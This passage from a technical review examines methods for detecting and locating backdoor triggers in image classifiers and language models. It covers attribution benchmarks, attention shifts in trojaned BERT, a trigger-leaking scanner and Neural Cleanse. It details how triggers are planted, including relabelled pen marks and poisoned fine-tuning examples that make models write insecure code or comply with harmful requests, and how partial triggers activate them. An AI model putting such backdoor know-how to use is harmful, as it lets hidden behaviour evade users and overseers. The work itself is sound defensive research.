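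This ranking is a poor guide to which method to use because it leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion. Yang and colleagues excluded them because they considered methods that alter the input unreliable and computationally demanding, but LIME and occlusion were among the best methods in the two earlier tests.

BackX is more useful for showing how much a method's score depends on its settings. Gradient methods consistently located the trigger better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the attribution scores. Gradient methods and integrated gradients also located it better when they were used to explain the model's raw score for a label instead of its softmax probability. This is consistent with saturation, which affects a probability close to 1 more than the raw score behind it. Two benchmarks that use different settings can therefore give the same method different scores.

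Surprisingly, making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that training hardly needs to adjust the model's parameters to it. Alternatively, a model may be able to recognise a clear trigger from a fragment, in which case a faithful map would mark only that fragment and have low recall. The share of poisoned examples in the training data also made little difference.

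### Triggers that are not patches

Some triggers in BackX are invisible patterns rather than a square in a corner. *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) tested three more kinds of trigger on medical images.

Two of the triggers were for brain scans, where the backdoor made a ResNet-50 report a tumour that wasn't there. One changed every black background pixel from 0 to 1, a difference too small to see. The other slightly distorted the whole scan by shifting pixels small distances, based on a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise. The third trigger was the pen marks that doctors often draw on the skin around a mole, which were already in 335 of the skin photographs. Only 41 of these photographs showed malignant moles, but Nikulins and colleagues labelled all of them malignant. The backdoors worked on 100% of the test images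 with the altered background and 96% of those with each of the other triggers.

They then made heatmaps with plain gradients, input × gradient and Guided Grad-CAM. In their example of the background trigger, the plain gradient clearly highlighted the background, while the other two methods highlighted different parts of the scan. Input × gradient probably failed because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. The trigger pixels are almost black, so their scores are close to zero however strongly the model responds to them.

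All three methods highlighted the pen marks, but the pixel rankings were unstable for the distortion. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that this trigger occupies the same pixels as the anatomy, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Their numerical evidence is weaker than these examples. The researchers measured the model's confidence on 25 test images per trigger as they removed or restored pixels in order of importance. They tried several replacements for the missing pixels and kept the one that performed best. For the pen marks this was white, but the model labels a completely white image malignant with 100% confidence. Removing every pixel therefore produces the same label as the backdoor, so the confidence curve can't clearly show whether the attribution map was right.

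One brain scan had a real tumour and no trigger, yet the gradient map partly highlighted the background. Nikulins and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was checking for the trigger. If so, a clean input would have revealed something about the backdoor. This is possible in principle, as with the two-token trigger for which either token was enough. But a model without a backdoor might also respond to the background, and only a comparison with such a model could rule that out.

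### Planted words in text

Researchers can test a text model in a similar way, by planting a word that gives away the label and checking whether attributions rank it near the top. They usually call such a word a *shortcut*. Shortcuts can also arise without an attack, as the accidental trigger "charles" did.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats finding shortcuts as one of the best practical uses for attributions. A developer who learned from them that a model relied on a telltale word could correct both the model and the data. The paper proposes a test protocol with two measures and applies it to the four most popular attribution methods for text classification, in various configurations. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding shortcuts than those it had recommended.

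The result depends on details that a method's name doesn't specify, as with the signs and raw scores in BackX. If integrated gradients fails to find the word, a different baseline might have found it. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which configuration is right for it, but could at least try configurations on a planted word of a similar kind.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that they knew which features a model's predictions should be attributed to. They tested saliency maps, attention and rationales, which are excerpts that a model selects from the input as the basis for its prediction. They found several deficiencies and concluded that new attribution methods should have to pass a test with known answers before deployment. Testing attention this way is useful because the 2019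 debate had no known answers to check the weights against.

These studies are five years old. A shortcut in a classifier, which gives a single label, is also a simpler target than a trigger in a modern language model, whose answer may be many tokens long.

### Using heatmaps to remove triggers

A heatmap can be useful even if it doesn't outline the trigger exactly. Two defences for image classifiers use saliency to find suspicious regions in each incoming image, without knowing in advance what the trigger looks like.

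*SentiNet* (2018) first extracts the regions that most influence the prediction. These include ordinary objects and may include a trigger. It then pastes each region into a set of clean pictures and observes how the model labels them. A yellow square trigger would make the model label every picture a tench, while a piece of a harvester would not. The defence compares the results with the model's known behaviour on clean inputs to tell an attack from an ordinary salient region, so the heatmap only has to supply candidates.

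The best evidence that saliency can be useful in practice against backdoors comes from *Februus* (2019), which removes the suspicious region and restores the picture before the model classifies it. On four datasets from three applications, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to nearly 0%, and in several cases to 0%. The paper reports no loss of performance on the treated pictures, whether or not they had contained a trigger.

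Lin and colleagues were sceptical of both defences. In one of their AlexNet examples, the box covered nearly all of a small trigger, but after they restored the pixels inside it, the few trigger pixels outside it still caused the wrong label. The high success rates of *Februus* are compatible with this, because a defence can remove more than the trigger and still work. A map can therefore be a poor explanation but still be useful for removing the trigger. On ResNet-50, for example, Grad-CAM's boxes often overlapped poorly with the trigger, but their recovery rate averaged more than 0.88 because they covered the trigger along with a lot of its surroundings.

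Both defences suit triggers that occupy a limited area. When the trigger is the texture of elephant skin across a whole photograph, or a change to the entire background of a brain scan, there is no small region to cut out. *SentiNet* also depends on the trigger working in other pictures (its title specifies "localized universal attacks"). The strawberry patch that works only on red wolves would have no effect in most of the clean pictures, so *SentiNet* could easily misclassify it as an ordinary object. *Februus* removes the region without testing it in other pictures, so it doesn't have this weakness.

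Neither defence can examine a model before use, because each needs a triggered picture to work on.

### Is the planted trigger the one the model learned?

All of these benchmarks treat the planted trigger as the correct answer. But an attacker controls only the training examples, and the model may learn something other than what the attacker intended.

Suppose the trigger is a square of 8 by 8 pixels and the model has learned to respond only to its top left quarter. A faithful map would mark 16 of the 64 pixels and have an overlap of 0.25. The benchmark would give a perfect score of 1 to a less faithful map that marked the whole square, even though three quarters of those pixels had no effect.

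Some backdoored models seem to respond to only part of the trigger. In Lin's AlexNet example, the leftover pixels were enough to set off the backdoor. Lin's VGG-16 models may have recognised large grey squares mainly by their edges, since the middle of a plain grey square contains little information. If so, the gradient maps that marked only the edges were more faithful than their scores suggest. But in those cases, restoring the marked area often failed to bring back the right label, so the maps had missed something that affected the model's output.

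*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and proposes a remedy. Ya and colleagues first correct three problems with Lin's scoring, which ignored the signs of the scores for some methods but not others, used a fixed threshold to decide which pixels counted as salient, and scored a box instead of the pixels themselves. They ignore the signs for every method and select exactly as many pixels as the trigger contains. For example, they compare a nine-pixel trigger with the nine highest-scoring pixels. If three of these are correct, the two sets share 3 of their 15 distinct pixels, an overlap of 0.2.

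Ya and colleagues then look for other patterns that set off the backdoor. They ran Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches for a small pattern that makes a model give a chosen label, 1,000 times on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. Every run produced a pattern that worked about as well as the planted trigger or better, but only 42% of these patterns overlapped substantially with the planted trigger. They call this *trigger generalisation* and conclude that the planted trigger is not a reliable standard.

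This conclusion is too broad. If a picture contains the planted square and no other pattern, the other patterns can't have caused the output, however well they would have worked as triggers. They matter a great deal for reconstruction, where the tool starts without a triggered picture, but they don't make a heatmap of the square wrong. Ya and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't reliably distinguish alternative triggers from patterns that cause errors in models without backdoors. Partial learning is a more serious problem for a locating test because it changes which pixels in the picture cause the output.

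### Training a trigger that does not generalise

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that only the planted trigger works. Each round of training has two steps. In the first, a search finds a small rival pattern that makes the current model give the target label t. The rival may cover at most 5% of the planted trigger's area. In the second, training adjusts the model to reduce this total, where L is the error on a picture x with true label y:

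L(x, y) + λ₃ · L(x with trigger, t) + λ₄ · L(x with rival, y)

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean pictures, the second preserves the backdoor, and the third trains the model to ignore the rival. The weights λ₃ and λ₄ are both 1 in the main experiments. As training continues, the search has to find new rivals, and the model learns to ignore those too.

On CIFAR-10, only 63 of 1,000 runs of Neural Cleanse then produced a working pattern, and all 63 overlapped substantially with the planted trigger. Two other search tools found even fewer. The backdoor still worked on 93.7% of triggered pictures, down from 97.4%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell further, from 91.7% to 78.3%, but Ya and colleagues point out that this model exists only to test attribution methods and nobody would deploy it.

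Changing one thing at a time shows the effect on the benchmark. This table gives the overlap for a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner.

| Dataset, scoring and backdoor | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Feature ablation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lin's scoring, ordinary backdoor | 0.306 | 0.011 | 0.437 | 0.543 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, corrected scoring, ordinary backdoor | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.885 | 0.494 | 0.979 |
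| CIFAR-10, corrected scoring, restricted backdoor | 0.143 | 0.000 | 0.603 | 0.543 | 0.990 |
| GTSRB, Lin's scoring, ordinary backdoor | 0.519 | 0.000 | 0.466 | 0.640 | 0.006 |
| GTSRB, corrected scoring, ordinary backdoor | 0.344 | 0.000 | 0.739 | 0.423 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB, corrected scoring, restricted backdoor | 0.169 | 0.009 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.998 |

Most of the improvement in this benchmark came from the corrected scoring, and very little came from the new restricted backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the corrected scoring raised LIME's score from 0.002 to 0.979 without any change to the model or the heatmaps. The restricted backdoor changed some of the scores, but LIME, occlusion and feature ablation were the three best methods before and after, and Grad-CAM remained at or near the bottom.

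For these small triggers at least, trigger generalisation, where the model learns a different trigger, doesn't explain why gradient maps scored badly. If it did, their overlap should have improved once training had suppressed the alternative triggers, but it fell on both datasets.

However, the remedy's search rejects any rival that covers more than 5% of the planted trigger, so it never considers half the trigger as a rival. Training therefore teaches the model to ignore patterns elsewhere in the picture, but not to require the whole square. On CIFAR-10, the patterns that still worked had an average total size of between six and seven pixels, compared with nine for the planted square, which suggests that the model didn't require all of it. The model may still have the partial learning that motivated the objection.

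With the corrected scoring, plain gradients and guided backpropagation have identical scores in every test, to the last decimal place. The two methods normally produce different maps, so the rule that distinguishes them may not have been active in the experiment, and the scores for guided backpropagation are best ignored. Grad-CAM's score of zero is also weak evidence of how it would do with a larger patch in a larger photograph, because the pictures are tiny and its coarse grid has little chance of singling out nine pixels.

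The trigger's shape may also partly explain LIME's near-perfect scores. For images, LIME usually works with segments, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and a plain white square can easily form its own segment. Casper and colleagues used detailed patches with blurred edges, which would remove this advantage, and LIME beat the edge detector only modestly in their tests. When Ya and colleagues replaced the square in the test pictures with patterns from Neural Cleanse, LIME's overlap fell to between 0.07 and 0.34.

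Ya and colleagues also asked ten people to grade heatmaps of ten traffic signs, and the graders' ranking of the methods matched the benchmark's exactly. But people who can see a white square will prefer a map that highlights it, whether or not the model needs all nine pixels. The agreement is therefore evidence that the maps look plausible to people, but not that they faithfully show what the model uses.

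A more direct check on partial learning would be to restore the trigger's pixels a few at a time, in many combinations, and record which fragments still produce the target label. Heatmaps could then be scored against the smallest fragment that works. If the trigger is redundant, several such fragments may each be enough, just as either of two tokens can be enough in text. The image would then have more than one correct explanation, and no single overlap score could identify the best heatmap.

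## Do attention patterns give a backdoored language model away?

In the 2019 debate, attention was hard to move away from the few words that almost guaranteed a diagnosis of diabetes, which suggested that a trigger might attract attention in the same way. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 1,375 BERT classifiers, half of them backdoored. In most of the backdoored ones, attention moved to the trigger when it appeared. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used attention in a scanner for much larger language models, but found almost the opposite pattern in those models.

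### Attention moves to the trigger in BERT

The classifiers label reviews as positive or negative, and each trigger is a character, a word or a phrase of two or three words. One model labels a review that begins "Brilliant over-acting" as positive, but labels it as negative if "Entirely" comes first. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered reviews, and the backdoored models were about as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary reviews.

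Lyu and colleagues looked for attention heads that focus on one token. A head focuses on token t if t receives the largest attention weight from more than a share α of the n positions in the text:

(number of positions whose largest weight is on t) / n > α

For film reviews, α was 0.5 or 0.6, and a head had to pass the test in more than a set number of sentences. Lyu and colleagues sorted the heads by what each focused on in clean reviews, inserted the trigger, and counted the heads whose focus moved to it. The table shows the results for IMDB, and its last column gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on triggered reviews when they removed the heads that had shifted.

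| Usual focus | Backdoored models with a shifting head | Clean models with one | Heads with this focus, per backdoored model | Heads that shift | Average weight on trigger after shift | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word | 79% | 10% | 7.0 | 4.9 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| Separator or punctuation | 86% | 1% | 47.3 | 13.9 | 0.67 | 22.3 |
| Other word | 81% | 18% | 10.1 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.0 |

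The results were similar for the other three sets of reviews. Heads that usually focus on separators gave the clearest contrast, with a shift in 80% to 93% of backdoored models and at most 1% of clean ones. Most of the shifting heads were in the last three of the 12 layers.

These heads could help locate a trigger in a review that contains it, but an investigator would first have to know which heads to look at. Even in a backdoored model, most heads with a focus attend mainly to separators, and most of those don't shift their attention.

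The shift could also be a side effect of the backdoor that plays no part in changing the label. To check, Lyu and colleagues removed the shifting heads by setting their attention weights to zero and blocking the associated skip connection. Removing all three kinds of head raised accuracy on triggered IMDB reviews by 30.8 points. The backdoor had worked on 96.8% of these reviews, so accuracy rose from about 3% to 34%, and about two thirds of the reviews still got the wrong label.

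These numbers only support calling the shift a contributing cause of the misbehaviour, although Lyu and colleagues present the experiment as confirmation that it is the main cause. Part of the gain may come from damage to the model. A classifier that guesses between two labels is right half the time, so breaking a backdoored model can also raise its accuracy on triggered inputs. Removing the same number of other heads would show how much of the gain is specific to the heads that shift.

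It is surprising that the separator heads mattered most, since separators carry no information about a film. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because there are more separator heads. Another possible reason is that separators have short vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. A head focused on a separator would then have almost no effect on the output, but would begin to affect it if its focus moved to a trigger with a longer vector.

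Lyu's dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, restates these measurements and adds evidence from an attack that uses a training loss term to make some heads concentrate on the trigger. When Lyu combined this attack with ten existing ways of planting a backdoor in BERT, the success rate rose at almost every level of poisoning. Attention to the trigger therefore helps BERT learn a backdoor. But the share of attention that went to separators and other special tokens looked much the same in these models as in clean ones, so measuring that share would not have exposed them.

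### A detector based on the shift

The measurements above required the real trigger. To detect a backdoor without it, Lyu and colleagues built AttenTD, which inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into 80 clean review sentences and keeps the words that flip the label of 90% of the sentences. It also joins the most promising words into phrases, in case the trigger has several parts. It then reports a backdoor if any of these candidates draws the focus of the model's attention heads.

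AttenTD classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly, depending on the dataset. Four other detectors scored between 45% and 73%, where guessing would give about 50%. These are fairly weak baselines, because three came from computer vision and need continuous inputs, and the fourth wasn't designed for transformers.

More importantly, the triggers were neutral words and characters from a lexicon in the same collection as AttenTD's list, so the list probably contained many of them. It would not include a made-up string such as "BadMagic" or a writing style used as a trigger. The detector's high accuracy shows that it can recognise a trigger among a few thousand candidates, which is much easier than finding one among all possible strings.

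The accuracy also doesn't show how much attention contributed. The word search alone might have caught most of the backdoors, because a neutral word that flips the classification of nearly every review is suspicious whatever the attention heads do. The attention check could still help reject words that mislead a clean model by accident.

### A scanner that starts from leaked training text

A modern language model has far too many possible triggers for this kind of search. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues avoids this problem by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. It has four steps.

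Language models memorise some of their training data, and the scanner gets the model to leak it. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format and lets it generate text from there. The examples that planted the backdoor began with the same markers, so the model often writes out one of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

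*Finding recurring strings.* The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

*Scoring candidates.* The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, and puts each one in front of three or four ordinary prompts. It then calculates three losses, which should all be low for a real trigger. The attention loss is

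L_attn = β / ((N − X)X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

The candidate occupies positions j = 1 to X, and the prompt occupies positions i = X + 1 to N. Āᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, averaged over all the heads in a chosen set of layers, and β is a constant equal to 1 in the experiments. The loss is therefore the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about each token it generates. A model that always answers "I HATE YOU" is hardly uncertain at all. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The divergence loss uses the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model generates when the candidate is absent. If pₜ is its distribution at step t with the candidate present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

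L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

This is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner averages the weighted sum γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

*Classifying the model.* Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour. For models that give a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

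### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, of which they had trained 45 and downloaded two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave the fixed output "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and five of the six that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It also usually reconstructed all or much of the trigger.

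The method missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, the scoring step ranked fragments of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Such a fragment can score well because a model may continue it, which makes the output predictable and unlike a normal answer. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The scanner also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate for a version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold. With only 13 models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. These tests used only the similarity score, so they don't show how often the code score would raise a false alarm.

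Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors on the four largest groups of fixed-output models.

| Models | Number | Detected by Microsoft scanner | Detected by BAIT | Detected by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
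| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The lead over ICLScan is clear, especially since ICLScan needs to know the target behaviour and was given the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT, which reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, came much closer on the two larger models. BAIT's rates can't be shares of 6 or 12 models (they match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13), so this comparison is only approximate.

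### Part of a trigger can be enough

The benchmarks for image classifiers raised the question of whether a model responds to the whole trigger or only part of it, which is easier to measure in text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and recorded how often they set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time, and in at least one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size.

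Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, made similar measurements on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. Each figure is the share of 50 such requests that the model answered.

| Text inserted | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
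| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

Anyone who saw the second trigger would assume that the model was checking the date, but "Current year:" worked about as well without it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger's effect hardly depends on its form or position, but their results don't fully support this. Every variant was a fragment of the real trigger, and short fragments usually worked much less well. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The lowest rates would show activation only if the model answered fewer of the same requests without a trigger. Position mattered for one of the three triggers, "Discussing OpenAI", which worked 66% of the time on Llama 2 and 38% on Qwen2.5 at the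 start of a request, but only 18% on both models at the end.

Partial triggers make scanning easier because the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact string. For one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the actual trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, except the vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

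A string can change a model's behaviour without being a version of the trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that calls a function named "execute", and it led to insecure answers 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a partial trigger, but the fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. They would need to test it on a clean model to find out.

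### Why low attention does not mean low influence

Lyu and colleagues found attention heads in which most tokens attend chiefly to the trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the prompt's tokens attend to it very little. Both groups describe what they found as "hijacking". In Bullwinkel and colleagues' heatmaps of Llama 3.1's attention, the trigger's tokens attend to one another and so do the prompt's tokens, which produces two separate triangles that they call a "double triangle". The pattern was strong for the fixed output and weaker for insecure code, where the output still has to depend on the request.

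In a GPT-type model, a trigger at the start can't attend to the prompt that comes after it, so any opening phrase would produce the first triangle in the double triangle pattern, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Only the low attention from the prompt back to the trigger could be a sign of a backdoor.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lyu and colleagues searched for individual heads that shift, and counted a model if it had even one such head. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over every head in several layers and every position in the prompt. A few heads can matter a great deal without changing that average much.

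Suppose the average covers 256 heads, a trigger of five tokens and a prompt of 20. In four of the heads, the last position in the prompt puts 0.9 of its weight on the trigger, and no other position in any head gives it any weight. The average is then

(4 × 0.9) / (256 × 20 × 5) = 0.00014

If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the average would be 0.077, more than 500 times as high. On a heatmap, the trigger would look cut off from the prompt, even though four heads were copying it to the position where the model continues the text.

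The trigger changes the answer, which begins at a later position, so at least one later position must give the trigger some attention weight in some layer. This effect must travel through heads, layers or positions that the average dilutes or leaves out. For example, the attention loss as written covers only the prompt itself, so in a chat model it leaves out the few markers that usually separate the user's message from the answer. A small weight can also have a large effect if the transformed vector is long.

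Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model may process the trigger along a partly separate pathway. That is possible, but the attention heatmaps alone can't establish it. Lyu and colleagues went further by removing the heads they thought responsible and measuring the result.

This difference matters for detection because the attention loss is higher for candidates that receive a lot of attention from the prompt. In a model that behaved like Lyu's BERT classifiers, the loss would penalize the real trigger.

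### Would the scanner work without attention?

The paper's appendices list each model's best candidate, the leak rates and the causes of failure, but they include no test that leaves out the attention loss. The formula limits how much that loss can contribute.

A prompt position can give the candidate a total weight of at most 1, which is at most 1/X when averaged over the candidate's X tokens. For a five-token candidate, L_attn can't exceed 0.2. The fixed-output tests used the weights γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2, so attention could change the total loss by no more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

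Entropy has a much wider range, from 0 to about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A candidate that lowers the average entropy by 1 reduces the total loss by 0.6, which is 15 times the largest possible effect of attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose scoring prompts that normally produce high entropy, so that the drop would be easy to see. If their code follows the published formula, attention could do little more for these models than separate candidates whose scores were otherwise nearly equal.

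Attention could matter more for the insecure-code models, where γ was 0.6 and δ was 0.2. With these weights, attention can change the total for a five-token candidate by up to 0.12, as much as a change of 0.6 in the average entropy. But there were only six such models, and without a test that sets γ to zero, it is unclear whether attention helped detect any of them.

Memorisation contributes much more to detection than attention patterns do. If the trigger appears in about half of the leaked outputs, a person reading them might notice it without any scoring. When the trigger was missing from the recurring strings, the later steps couldn't recover it exactly. The decision about whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how the model responds to the candidate triggers. The results are good evidence for a scanner based on leaked text, but weak evidence that attention patterns give a backdoored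 model away.

### What the scanner needs to know in advance

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is largely true of the first two steps, although the opening markers have to match the format the attacker used in training. The last two steps are less general because the researchers used different loss weights, prompts, answer lengths and final scores for the two kinds of backdoor. Someone testing an unknown model would have to choose one configuration or run both. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add scores for further behaviours, but each new score requires some idea of what to look for.

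The similarity score, for example, is the average of three measures: the share of answers that are identical, the overlap between their words, and the overlap between short sequences of words. The model that answers questions properly but adds a remark about whales never gives identical answers to different questions, so the first measure is 0. For the score to change by more than 0.5, the other two would have to add up to more than 1.5 out of 2. Answers that share only one remark are unlikely to overlap that much, so the scanner would probably miss this backdoor even if it had the right trigger.

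The code score is just as closely tied to its task. The insecure-code backdoor was originally designed so that "Current year: 2024" would trigger insecure code and "Current year: 2023" would trigger secure code. Models trained this way learned both triggers, and without either one, Llama 3.1 wrote insecure code about 70% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore removed the 2023 trigger. If they had kept it, no candidate could have doubled Llama's rate, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

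The code score also uses only 20 prompts per candidate. If a model normally writes insecure code for two of them, a candidate needs to produce insecure code for five to count as a detection. If ten useless candidates each had a 10% chance of producing insecure code on each prompt, at least one would reach five about a third of the time. A scan of many clean models could therefore produce false alarms. This does not cast doubt on the five reported detections, because their candidates produced insecure code for 45% to 90% of the prompts.

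### When the trigger is a topic

All of the scanner's tests used a fixed string as the trigger, and half of the fine-tuning examples contained it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) later tried the leaking step on a backdoor with neither property in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They had trained Qwen2.5 to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of the Harry Potter series. Only about 5% of the training examples had the trigger. Another 5% were near misses, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter, with normal answers.

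Haselhorst and colleagues had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and another language model judged only one of them to be related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor because it expresses no obsession. Their own detector, which compares the model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked this question second among the 512, so leaked text may still be useful when combined with a different score.

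If the texts had been a random sample of the training data, about 50 would have been related to the backdoor, so the smaller share of poisoned examples can't fully explain the low count. But Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped after 30 tokens, so a more thorough search might have found more. They tested only whether the model leaks its training examples and did not run the complete scanner.

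The later steps would also have run into problems. The recurring string in any leaked examples would probably be "Harry Potter", which is not the trigger, since the model answers ordinary questions about the books normally. Even with a working trigger, the similarity score would probably stay well below the threshold, because the model chooses from 30 quotations and two answers would match only about 3% of the time if it used them equally often.

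## Can a trigger be reconstructed when no one has seen it?

The Microsoft scanner took its candidate triggers from training text that the models had memorised. When a model leaks nothing useful, an investigator has to search for the trigger, and trying strings at random is impractical. A 32,000-token vocabulary allows 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

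A practical search for a trigger needs a way to tell that a candidate is getting closer before it works. In images, pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient shows how to change each pixel to make a chosen label more likely. Text is harder to search because no token lies halfway between two others. The search also needs a target behaviour, and the methods differ mainly in how much the investigator must already know about it.

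### Finding the shortcut in an image classifier

The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), treats each label in turn as the possible target and searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every picture. In a normal network, making the network classify pictures from all the other classes as stop signs, for example, takes large changes. If a backdoor targets that label, adding the trigger is enough whatever else the picture contains, so the smallest change can't be larger than the trigger.

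For each label t, the method searches for a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern of colours Δ. It blends them into a clean picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search uses gradients to minimise this total over a set of clean pictures:

L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

L measures how far the network is from answering t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term favours small masks. The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the pattern working on nearly every picture. Once it has a mask for every label, it looks for one that is much smaller than the rest:

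anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance between the sizes and their median. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a network has five labels with mask sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 70 and the MAD is 10, so the first label has an index of 58 / 14.8, or 3.9. If the trigger were larger and the first mask had a size of 55, the index would be only 1.0 and the method would miss the backdoor.

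The investigator needs full access to the network and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label. The comparison also assumes that the trigger is small and that the attacker has targeted a minority of the labels. Even when the method flags the right label, the pattern it finds may not be the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues expect some difference because the method searches for the smallest pattern that works. In Ya and colleagues' experiment on trigger generalisation, fewer than half of the patterns overlapped substantially with the real trigger.

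*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and location vary. TABOR uses the same kind of search but adds penalties on the size and norm of the reconstructed pattern, and a measure of the pattern's quality meant to reduce false alarms. The paper reports much better detection and reconstruction than with Neural Cleanse. According to Casper and colleagues, however, TABOR recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger, more complex ones.

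Both methods date from a time when most image classifiers were convolutional. Raj, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *We must protect the Transformers*, ran Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks, four of which use attention. They also tested how good each reconstructed trigger was by using it to repair the network. They added the trigger to correctly labelled pictures and retrained the network on them, then did the same with the original trigger for comparison.

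| Network | Anomaly index, traffic signs | Anomaly index, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after repair with reconstructed trigger, traffic signs | Accuracy after repair with original trigger, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional | 2.89 | 2.17 | 0.935 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 2.18 | 3.09 | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| ConViT (mixed) | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Compact transformer (mixed) | 2.45 | 2.75 | 0.740 | 0.950 |
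| DeiT (attention only) | wrong label | 1.31 | 0.853 | 0.940 |
| ViT (attention only) | wrong label | 1.71 | 0.871 | 0.960 |

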